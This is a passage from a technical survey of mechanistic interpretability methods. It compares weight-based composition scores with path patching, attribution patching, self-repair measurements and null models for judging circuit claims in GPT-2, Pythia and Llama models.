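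Patching pairs of heads gives better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues corrupted an earlier head, recorded the resulting output of a later one, and inserted only that output into a clean run. In Llama-3.1-8B, this showed that information about rule conditions passes from heads 11.12 and 12.3 to head 19.12, which supports the claim that heads that read the rules come before heads that use them. Because the heads in between can also respond to the corruption, the method does not show that the links are direct.

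They also removed about 3% of the heads, which reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to nearly zero, far lower than when they removed the same share at random. The removed heads are clearly important for the task, but the result does not establish their causal order.

### Why positions matter

An attention head can do different things at different tokens. Automatic methods for finding circuits often ignore this and give each connection a single score, summed over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues identify two errors this causes in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). A connection that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of zero, even though it has a large effect at both. A connection with small effects at many tokens can also outrank one that is crucial at a single token.

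To measure the first error, Haklay and colleagues ranked connections in GPT-2 small on the names task in two ways, one of which let positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between different samples of the data ranked in the same way. For the second error, the corresponding differences were 17.5% and 3.6%.

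Like pooling different texts, ignoring positions can create false chains. If A influences B only at the first name, and B influences C only at the end of the sentence, A appears to come before C in a graph without positions. But A affects C only if something carries B's output from the first name to the end.

The method of Haklay and colleagues scores connections separately at each position and also scores those that attention creates between positions. For a key at an earlier token, for example, it replaces the key with its corrupted version, recomputes the head's attention and output, and estimates the effect of the changed output from the gradient of the metric. It handles values and queries the same way.

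When prompts differ in length, the same position can play a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into spans with shared roles, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can propose these spans, but they must occur in the same order in every prompt.

The resulting circuits reproduced the model's answers with far fewer connections. They used orders of magnitude fewer on a task where GPT-2 small must give a war an end year later than its start year. For Llama-3-8B on the names task, automatically proposed spans did slightly better than the hand-chosen ones, possibly because the hand-chosen spans came from research on GPT-2 small. Someone who studies order in a new model should therefore check which positions matter instead of assuming they are the same as in earlier models.

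### Faster estimates with attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or path. The example sentence about John and Mary has 13 tokens, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 1,872 runs. Testing every connection between heads at the same position, with queries, keys and values counted separately, would take more than 370,000 path patches.

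Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the metric M as a linear function of each activation a. If patching would change a by δ, the estimated effect is δ times the gradient of M with respect to a. For a path, the estimated effect is the change in the sender's output times the gradient of M with respect to the receiver's input.

The estimate is poor when the network responds nonlinearly, as attention often does. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and its attention to the first is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between their attention scores. If a patch moves s from 6 to −6, attention to the first token falls by 0.995. The slope at s = 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of just 0.03. Such errors matter for causal order because many links in a circuit, including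 those into the movers' queries, work by changing attention.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the error as ½ δ^T H δ plus a smaller remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from nonlinearity in the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based only on the component's curvature made the estimates worse.

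Zhang and Wang therefore compute the second-order term for the whole network, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example, the score is about 6, so the estimate is unreliable. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted fall only to 0.21, because the change is too large for one step. Splitting the patch into smaller steps helps in such cases. With five steps, they reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

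Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign and can be concentrated in a few components. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The researchers measured a small sample of components exactly, shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and used their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with using all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

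The components' errors also recur across prompts of the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual questions. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit works when many components are patched together.

This limitation affects the test for order. In the chain from the table, attribution patching correctly gives A and B an effect of 1 each. Adding these estimates predicts that corrupting both would change the output by 2, as in the parallel sum, but the true change is 1, so the joint experiment is still necessary.

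Path estimates can distinguish the two circuits, so they are useful for finding links to test. The experimenter should then confirm each link in the claimed order with an exact path patch. Links suggested by the weights or the heads' known roles are also worth testing, even when their estimates are close to zero, because saturated attention can hide a strong dependence.

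## When patching hides a dependence or creates one

Researchers usually judge a weight hierarchy by whether patching confirms it, but patching can mislead. A patch can leave the output unchanged even though the patched component matters, or it can change the output through a route that the model never uses on ordinary text.

### A backup that hides two components

Suppose the output is A + B, where component B computes 1 − A. On the clean prompt, A is 1, so B is 0.

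| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A, freeze B at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change only what B receives from A | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removing A doesn't change the output because B compensates, and removing B doesn't either because it was already 0. An experimenter who removed one component at a time and looked only at the output would leave both out of the circuit. Removing A with B frozen lowers the output by 1, A's full contribution.

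The weight from A to B is −1, so here the weights correctly show a link that is not visible in the output. Recording B's activation would also have revealed the link, since B rises from 0 to 1 when A is removed.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar toy model in which the second component, B, erases the first, A. If B computes −A, the output is always 0, and removing A raises B by 1, as it does when B is a backup. Only B's clean value distinguishes the two cases, because a backup is idle in the intact model and an eraser is active. Any account of how the intact model works should therefore include the eraser.

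### Self-repair in language models

The names circuit in GPT-2 small behaves much like the first example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup movers roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model then lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so their response accounts for part of the repair.

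To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect on the output distribution with the movers present and with them removed, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. Some heads at the top of the list were not among the eight documented backups, but they may be backups too. Freezing the top eight heads on the list worsened performance by 0.90, more than freezing the documented eight did.

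They also prove that a perfectly idle backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model, so no score computed from those three measurements can distinguish them. The proof does not cover weights, so a strong weight link from a known circuit member is a reasonable way to choose candidates for joint removal.

Some heads labelled as backups don't act as backups. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four labelled backups that most resemble movers, have about the same effect whether or not the movers are present. Other heads do compensate when the movers are absent. The effect of 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 switches from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

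Self-repair also occurs in larger models. McGrath and colleagues disabled whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 factual statements. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some later attention layers contributed more, and later MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

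Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit while everything else stays fixed. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. If a head loses its entire direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Such a gap is the usual sign that something has compensated for the loss.

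They found repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. The neurons responsible also changed from one prompt to another. On the tokens with the most repair for one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron in the last MLP was among the ten that contributed most to the repair at most 16% of the time. The component that compensates on one prompt is therefore a poor guide to which will do so on the next.

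Freezing a suspected backup, or removing it together with the original, exposes the hidden effect, but path patching may not. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M in which selected backup heads contributed more after the removal of a group of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The backups did not respond when the experiment removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The paper concludes that losing the direct input does not reproduce the backup response. The dependence probably runs through other components, so a path patch limited to the direct connection would not detect it.

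### Redundant induction heads

Redundancy can hide a component even when no other component responds to its removal. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A". The letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers for their randomly assigned labels, so the correct continuation is 0.

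All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head left it almost unchanged. With only the strongest head left, accuracy was still 98%. The heads' contributions add up, and several different subsets are enough to put the right label ahead. Accuracy measures only whether the right label wins, so it can stay the same while the margin shrinks. A continuous metric such as the logit difference is more sensitive, and keeping one head while removing the rest shows what that head can do by itself.

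Singh and colleagues used the same approach for the connections between layers. They removed first-layer heads while holding either the second layer's values or its attention patterns at their normal settings, to separate effects on where the second layer attends from effects on what it copies.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with values held | Accuracy with attention held |
|---|---|---|
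| Three previous-token heads | 69.9% | 99.9% |
| Other five heads | 99.3% | 34.3% |

The previous-token heads therefore mainly influence where the induction heads attend, and the other five mainly influence what they copy.

Removing the previous-token heads one at a time suggested that only head 2 mattered much. Keeping a single head in each layer showed that at least three of them could drive heads in the second layer. Head 2 could drive second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3, head 1 could drive second-layer head 3, and head 5 could drive second-layer heads 1 and 3. The best pair reached 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the sequence. The connections between the layers are therefore many-to-many, and removing heads one at a time had hidden most of them.

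Composition scores on the same model identified the strongest links, including those from head 2 to heads 1 and 3, but were otherwise hard to interpret. The results from isolated pairs show which paths can carry the signal, but not how much the intact model relies on each. The network is also very small and was trained on an artificial task. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads in language models do not seem to be self-repaired, which suggests that any redundancy among them works without a change in the remaining heads.

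### Interactions between mediators

A component's patching effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the patched component as a mediator, meaning that part of the effect of changing the prompt passes through it. The rest of the effect bypasses it through the residual stream and other heads. They compare the two directions of patching:

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with M corrupted)

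denoising effect = Y(corrupted, with M clean) − Y(corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

Here Y is the metric and M is the component. The interaction is positive if M contributes more when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and negative if it contributes less. They prove that the interaction equals δ_M^T H δ_B, where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in what bypasses the component, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The interaction is therefore zero if the later computation is linear over the relevant range, and small if the two prompts barely differ.

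In GPT-2 small, on 1,000 names prompts corrupted with three different names, the interaction is large enough to change which heads appear in the circuit. Restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 heads when corrupted in a clean run, but only 5.5 does when restored in a corrupted run.

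Disagreement between noising and denoising is the sign to look for, but using more similar prompts is a poor way to reduce it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names, the noising and denoising rankings of heads nearly matched (a correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.51), but all four of the circuit's induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second. The swapped prompts still contain a repeated name, so patching with them no longer tests whether the model detects repetition.

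It is better to report both directions and then patch components jointly. The cross-interaction of two heads is their joint noising effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It was negative for all 36 pairs of an inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as serial dependence, which fits the known circuit. But two heads acting in parallel would also give a negative value if their effects multiplied, so the evidence for the order still comes from path patching.

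Groups of heads can interact so strongly that corrupting one group has the opposite effect once another is corrupted. Corrupting all the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. It therefore makes little sense to call the outside heads helpful or harmful without saying whether the circuit is intact.

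A backup can exist even when the interaction is zero. In the opening example, if A is 0 on the corrupted prompt, B compensates exactly, so patching A has no effect in either direction and the interaction is zero. Only freezing B or recording its activation reveals the dependence. Tests on artificial models can also give false reassurance. Many benchmarks for circuit methods use transformers compiled from short programs, and in 99 of 129 such models every interaction was essentially zero.

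### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. Layer normalisation then causes effects that look like responses from later components. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the right token's logit when a head's output changes and nothing else responds except the final normalisation:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

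S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the intervention, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, which makes S′ smaller than S and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the intervention removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. More than half of the 0.5 seems to have been restored, although no later component has changed its output.

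Averaged roughly across many layers, this rescaling compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect. It can even reverse a head's apparent role. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a last-layer head's output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP layer comes later in that model, so the rescaling must be responsible. An experimenter who saw only the output could wrongly conclude that the head was harmful.

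A result that changes with the replacement value may have this problem. For another head in the same model, the scaling ratio exceeded 1 on every token when the replacement was zero, and on 91% of tokens when it came from other texts. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero as a replacement, freezing the normalisation factors, or patching paths instead of whole components. When Gong and colleagues froze the factors in the names circuit, the documented backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling does not explain most of that growth.

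Freezing a backup creates an unnatural state too. In the opening example, A and B are never both 0 unless someone intervenes. A drop in performance after freezing may come from general disruption, so the experiment needs a control. In the names circuit, freezing eight random heads reduced performance by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.90 for the eight selected heads, though the effect of freezing random heads varied widely.

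### Subspace patches and dormant pathways

Researchers sometimes replace a component's value along only one direction, rather than its whole output, to test whether that direction carries a particular feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have the expected effect on the output even if the model does not use the direction that way. The patch may activate a dormant parallel pathway, which can affect the output but normally does not.

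For example, suppose a component outputs two numbers, p, which equals the input x but has no effect on the output, and q, which is always 0 but would change the output if it varied. The input reaches the output by a separate route, so the output is x + 2q. In a run with x = 1, we replace the average of p and q with its value from a run with x = −1, keeping their difference fixed. The average moves from 0.5 to −0.5, so p becomes 0 and q becomes −1. The output is now 1 − 2 = −1, the same as in the run with x = −1.

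x reaches the output by the separate route, but the patch makes it seem that this component passes x along. Patching the whole component reveals the mistake, because p is −1 and q is 0 in the other run, so the output stays at 1. A direction is therefore suspect if patching it has a much larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it. Another check is to split the direction into p and q and patch each separately. Patching p alone does nothing because no later component reads it, and patching q alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. The weights can help with this split, since they show which part of a direction later components can read.

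In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition would then reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

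The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching, and Wu and colleagues credit their examples with advancing the field. Wu and colleagues' objection is a good reason not to discard a subspace merely because it fails one decomposition test, but an effect on the output is still not sufficient evidence for a pathway. A claim about causal order also needs evidence that the patched values occur on ordinary text and that the whole component has a comparable effect.

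### When a strong weight link shows no effect

A strong weight link that patching does not confirm may still be a real connection. The first check is whether the two prompts differ in any information the link carries, at a position where the downstream component can use it. If they do not, the experimenter needs different prompts.

If they do, the next step is to patch the path and record the reader's activation. A clear response shows that the connection works on these prompts, even if the output stays the same. In the opening example, B rises to 1 when its input from A changes. To test whether the connection also matters for the behaviour, the experimenter can freeze the components that respond to the change, or remove the likely substitutes at the same time.

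If the reader does not respond when one sender is patched, other senders may be supplying the same information. The experimenter can corrupt all the senders with strong links to that reader, then restore them one at a time. Singh and colleagues needed this kind of test to find the links from previous-token heads 1 and 5, which they could not detect by removing one head at a time. If restoring a sender brings back the reader's normal activation through the link in question, that is good evidence that the connection is real but redundant.

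These joint interventions disturb the model more than a single patch does, so they need matched controls. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal changed the output and damaged performance about as much as removing the name movers did. Removing the 16 best matches did not reveal the backups, whose ranking was no better than chance. The original result therefore depended on which heads were missing, not only on the amount of damage.

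If the reader stays unchanged throughout, we can reasonably conclude that the model does not use the link on the prompts tested. The link may serve another behaviour, as the one from 8.3 to 9.9 seems to, or it may be an interference weight. A strong weight justifies testing the link on other texts, but it does not show that the model uses the link.

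## Comparing a weight hierarchy with a patching result

Further patching can settle whether a single link is real. To judge a whole hierarchy, a researcher has to test whether the links found in the weights overlap with those found by patching more than they would by chance. The answer depends heavily on how the researcher defines chance.

The lists must also describe the same kind of link. Composition scores measure only direct connections into one input of the later head, so they should be compared with a path patch into that input, with the components in between held at their clean values.

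### Why agreement on direction means little

Both methods take the direction of a link from the layer order, so they will agree on the direction of every link they share.

The same problem affects rankings of heads from upstream to downstream. Suppose a model has heads A and B in the first layer, C and D in the second, and E and F in the third. Two rankings respect the layers but put the two heads within each layer in opposite orders. They disagree on everything the architecture leaves open, yet their rank correlation is 0.83. If both rankings instead order the heads within each layer at random, the average correlation is 0.91.

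A useful comparison is therefore about which of the permitted links exist. The six heads have 12 permitted pairs, four between each pair of layers. Suppose path patching finds four links (A to C, B to C, C to E, and C to F), and four pairs pass the weight-score threshold (A to C, A to D, C to E, and D to E). A to C and C to E are on both lists, with the same direction in each.

If the weight list were four permitted pairs chosen at random, it would share 4 × 4/12 = 1.33 links with the patching list on average. Of the 495 ways to choose four pairs out of 12, 201 share at least two with the patching list, a probability of 0.41. Two shared links are therefore no evidence that the weights identify the right connections.

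Counting pairs that the architecture forbids would make the same result look better. The six heads form 30 ordered pairs, and both methods necessarily find no link in the 18 forbidden ones. *F03 — Convergent Validity*, from the Mechanistic Validity website of criteria for judging claims about model internals, recommends Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The page classes values below 0.4 as poor. Kappa is 0.25 for the 12 permitted pairs but 0.42 for all 30.

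### Shuffling heads within layers

Drawing at random from the permitted pairs is still too lenient, because links may be more common between some layers than others. In the example, both lists contain two links from the first layer to the second, two from the second to the third, and none from the first to the third, a pattern that depth alone could produce.

A better null hypothesis keeps the weight graph but randomly shuffles the heads' labels within each layer. This preserves the number of links between layers and the shape of the graph, including any head with many links, and removes only the information about which head is which. With two heads in each of three layers, there are eight labellings, and in this example all eight share exactly two links with the patching list.

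| Definition of chance | Expected shared links | Probability of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Any four of the 30 ordered pairs | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Any four of the 12 permitted pairs | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| Heads relabelled within each layer | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Six heads are too few for this test to succeed, because the probability could not fall below one in eight even if all four links matched. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, which can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so a researcher would compare the real overlap with the overlap in a few thousand random shuffles.

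A larger overlap than the shuffle gives does not prove that the individual links are right. A head that writes strongly may have many links on both lists, which would raise the overlap even if the two methods often linked it to different heads. A stricter shuffle would also keep each head's number of incoming and outgoing links and randomise only the partners.

Agreement by layer is even weaker. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces the effect of persuasive text to a few attention heads that determine the answer, and compares patching with a composition score for the keys of those heads. Both the patching effects and the scores are generally larger several layers before the heads than immediately before them. This agreement helps find the relevant layers, but it does not test whether the two methods pick out the same heads within them.

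*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ranks all the permitted pairs of individual heads in GPT-2 small and measures how well the ranking picks out 36 heads with assigned roles, using the area under the precision–recall curve. These are a quarter of the model's heads, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. For query links, the projection kernel achieves 0.45, while the composition score achieves 0.23 and so does no better than chance.

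However, that test rewards selecting the right heads, not finding the links between them. A pair of circuit heads counts as a success even if patching finds no connection between them. Heads related to the name movers are mostly in later layers, so a measure that favours later layers would also score higher. A within-layer shuffle would remove that advantage.

### Comparing ranks instead of lists

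A researcher can avoid thresholds by comparing ranks. For each receiving head and input, the researcher ranks the possible senders within one layer by weight score and by patching effect, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The researcher averages these correlations over layers and receivers and can compare the result with the same average after shuffling.

Pooling layers can exaggerate or hide the agreement between a component's score and its measured effect. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used both weights and activations to score each component's influence on later attention heads. They then removed the component's output from what those heads read and measured the damage to the model's predictions. In Pythia-160M, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.84 with all layers pooled and 0.72 within layers. In Pythia-6.9B,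 it was 0.76 pooled and 0.86 within layers.

The within-layer figures probably make the ranking look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores. Components with similar scores would be harder to rank.

Noise in patching also limits how closely a weight hierarchy can match the patching result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that researchers often report circuits without measuring how much the circuits change with the data or settings, and argues for treating circuit discovery as statistical inference. In standard measurement theory, the correlation with a noisy measure cannot exceed the square root of that measure's reliability. If two patching experiments on separate sets of prompts correlate at 0.64, even a perfect weight score would correlate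 with either experiment at only about 0.8. It is therefore worth repeating the patching before attributing a modest correlation to the weight score.

### Choices to make before patching

The researcher has to fix the threshold for the weights before seeing the patching result, because adjusting it afterwards can easily produce a match. In the six-head example, a random list of four pairs shares at least two links with the patching list 41% of the time. Lowering the threshold to admit six pairs raises this to 73%.

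Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* recommends stating in advance the metric, threshold, dataset and the result that would count against the claim. It also recommends reporting the Jaccard index (the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either) over a range of thresholds. *Philosophy of Science* treats values above 0.6 from independent methods as strong agreement and values below 0.3 as a warning. These fixed cut-offs can mislead because the index expected by chance depends on the length of the lists. In the six-head example the index is 2/6, or 0.33, but random choices from the permitted pairs would average 0.22.

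The comparison also needs a rule for breaking ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs, one dense and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They selected the ten heads with the most connections in each, but many heads were tied. On successful predictions, breaking ties by the heads' order in the model gave a Jaccard index of 0.67 between the two sets, while breaking them at random gave 0.03, so the high figure came mostly from the shared tie-breaking rule.

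Sheng and Fu also extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model and compared groups of connections. The index was 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random lists of the same size in the sparse model. Although they compared models and repeated extractions, the same errors could affect a comparison of weights with patching.

### Ranking upstream heads from one forward pass

Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could recover the links of the names circuit without patching. Their method, UNPACK, runs the model once and saves its attention patterns and MLP activations. With these fixed, the input to each component is a sum of contributions from earlier components. UNPACK divides credit for the output among these components, then repeats this for the components that feed them. It can also start from a chosen head instead of the output, to rank the heads that feed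 its queries, keys or values.

The rankings depend on a particular prompt, so they are not a weight hierarchy. They also measure a component's contribution, which can be large even when removing that component would make no difference.

Chen and colleagues ran 100 names prompts through GPT-2 small and ranked heads from layer 1 upwards. For each expected role, the table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head with that role and how often any such head appeared in the ranking.

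| Receiving heads | Input | Expected senders | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Queries | Inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| Name movers | Keys | Inhibition heads | 10 | 48% |
| Inhibition heads | Values | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| Inhibition heads | Values | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads | Keys | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

The inhibition heads rank first for the movers' queries but much lower for their keys, which matches the patching result of Wang and colleagues. Layer order alone could not produce this difference, because the same heads appear in both rows.

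Layers 7 and 8 each contain two inhibition heads among 12, so relabelling under the within-layer null would make any given head in those layers an inhibition head one time in six. Head 3.0 is the only duplicate-token head among the 12 in layer 3, so it would keep that label one time in 12. The probability of getting both first places by chance is therefore about one in 72. This is good evidence of agreement about particular heads, though weaker than first place among roughly a hundred candidates might suggest.

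Heads 0.1 and 0.10, which Chen and colleagues also class as duplicate-token heads, moved to the top of most rankings when they included layer 0. They checked this using control prompts with three different names. Head 0.1 still appeared in every ranking for the inhibition heads, and its average share of the credit rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Head 3.0's share fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, and induction head 5.5's share fell from 3.0% to 0.3%.

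A layer-0 head's high rank is therefore not evidence that the head plays a role in the names task. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads act like a bias term, contributing on every prompt. But head 0.1 still belongs in the circuit despite the control result, because path patching found that it affects the task. A head can write equally strongly on both kinds of prompt but write different information on each, and the total credit would not show the difference.

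Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a circuit that completes a war's end year with a year later than its start. With layer 0 excluded, the highest-ranked member of every expected group was in the top four. Scoring only the best member hides some misses, though. Of the six heads that should feed the MLP in layer 8, head 5.5 ranked second but 8.8 ranked 31st. This task also had no matching control prompt, so they could not check for contributions unrelated to the task.

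Ablation provides another check on such methods. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, use one forward pass to select attention routes that point towards the answer. On the names and induction tasks, removing these routes from three models usually did much more damage than removing random sets of the same size. A control matched only for size would not rule out an effect of depth, because removing any routes from some layers may do more damage than removing routes from others.

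### Can weights verify a circuit's organisation?

Mechanistic Validity gives two different answers about how weight analysis relates to patching. The one in *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism* starts from a philosophical definition of a mechanism as parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. On this view, patching shows that certain heads matter, while weight analysis can verify how they are organised without using activations. If one head writes to directions that another reads, the connection exists whether or not any input uses it.

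Mechanistic Validity's *B04 — Weight Alignment* makes the weaker claim that alignment is necessary for one head to build on another. It notes that aligned directions may never be active together on relevant inputs. The A05 page also states this limitation, so the disagreement is mainly about what "organisation" means.

The weaker claim is better because inspecting the weights can verify only that a route is available, not that the model uses it. The A05 page's definition requires the organisation to be responsible for the phenomenon, which an unused connection cannot be.

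The B04 page states even the necessary condition too strongly. Its basic score compares only the strongest direction of each matrix, but in the names circuit the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 travels mainly along the third-strongest component of 8.6. An MLP can also connect two heads whose directions do not match at all.

Weights can still provide supporting evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *Layers Overview* argues that agreement between different kinds of evidence counts for more because each kind fails in different ways. For example, an unnatural replacement activation can distort a patching result but cannot change a composition score. The Philosophy of Science page goes further and says that the two methods share almost no assumptions. But both methods take the layer order as given and usually treat heads as the units. If a researcher looks at the weights only for links that patching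 has already found, the weight result also depends on the patching result.

A good test, borrowed from psychology, is whether two methods agree more about the same circuit than about different circuits. This test matters for a weight-based hierarchy because the model's weights are the same for every task. If a list of weight links matches the names circuit no better than it matches the circuits for other tasks, the list probably reflects general-purpose heads.

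Little published evidence shows how well the methods agree. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the names circuit estimates a Jaccard index of 0.61, but it states that nobody has reported a systematic comparison, so the estimate is not reliable. The same page describes the link from duplicate-token to inhibition heads as inferred from layer order, although Wang and colleagues tested it by path patching. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* reports an index near zero between a weight classifier and attribution patching in the project's own work. It offers three possible explanations: one method is flawed, the two detect different real properties, or the circuit is poorly defined.

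### Four possible outcomes

The comparison has four possible outcomes for each pair of heads. In the table, a weight link is present if its score passes the threshold fixed in advance. A causal effect is present if patching the sender changes both the receiver's activation and the behaviour.

| Weight link | Causal effect | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The model uses the direct link, or the effect takes another route between the same heads | Patch only the direct path, then remove the matching directions and see whether the effect disappears |
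| Present | Absent | The link serves another behaviour, the receiver does not attend to the right token, self-repair hides the effect, or the weight is interference | Record the receiver's activation, freeze possible backups, and try prompts that vary the information the link could carry |
| Absent | Present | Another component carries the signal, the channel is narrow, or the patch created an unnatural state | Hold the components in between at their clean values, score singular components separately, and repeat with a different replacement activation |
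| Absent | Absent | There is no important link on these prompts, or both methods missed a narrow and redundant one | Patch likely substitutes together, and check that both methods can detect a known link of similar strength |

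## Later layers that do not depend on earlier ones

Causal depth is the number of steps a behaviour needs, while a component's layer number only limits how many steps can come before it. For example, a head in layer 30 that reads only the token embeddings produces its result in one step, and the same head could have computed that result in layer 0. A confirmed link between an early layer and a late one therefore does not show how many steps a behaviour takes.

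A computation can also look deeper than it is because it runs in more dependent steps than it needs. Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven dependent steps, but adding them in pairs takes three. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) applies this reasoning to Mamba, an architecture that can process text one token at a time but can also compute the same result with far fewer dependent steps.

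A transformer's residual stream creates many short routes from input to output. In an attention-only model with 12 layers and fixed attention patterns, information can pass through each layer or bypass it, which gives 4,096 routes. Only one uses all 12 layers, and 924 use exactly six. How much the routes of each length contribute depends on the trained model.

### Removing long paths

Elhage and colleagues devised a way to measure this. With the attention patterns fixed, layer l adds H_l x to the stream x, where H_l is a linear map. The output of a two-layer model, before the conversion to logits, is then

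(I + H_2)(I + H_1)x = x + H_1 x + H_2 x + H_2 H_1 x.

The last term contains all the paths through two heads. No activation holds it separately, so an experimenter can't simply set it to zero. The method instead uses repeated runs:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Record the loss, which now reflects only the direct path from the embedding to the output.
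3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Paths through one head now contribute as well.
4. Repeat step 3. Each further run admits paths that are one head longer.

Suppose the stream starts as the single number 1, the first layer adds half of what it reads, and the second adds a fifth of what it reads. The full model outputs 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. In step 2, both layers read 1 and save 0.5 and 0.2, and the output is 1. Step 3 outputs 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. During that run the second layer reads 1.5 and saves 0.3, so the next run outputs 1.8. The added 0.1 comes from the path through both layers.

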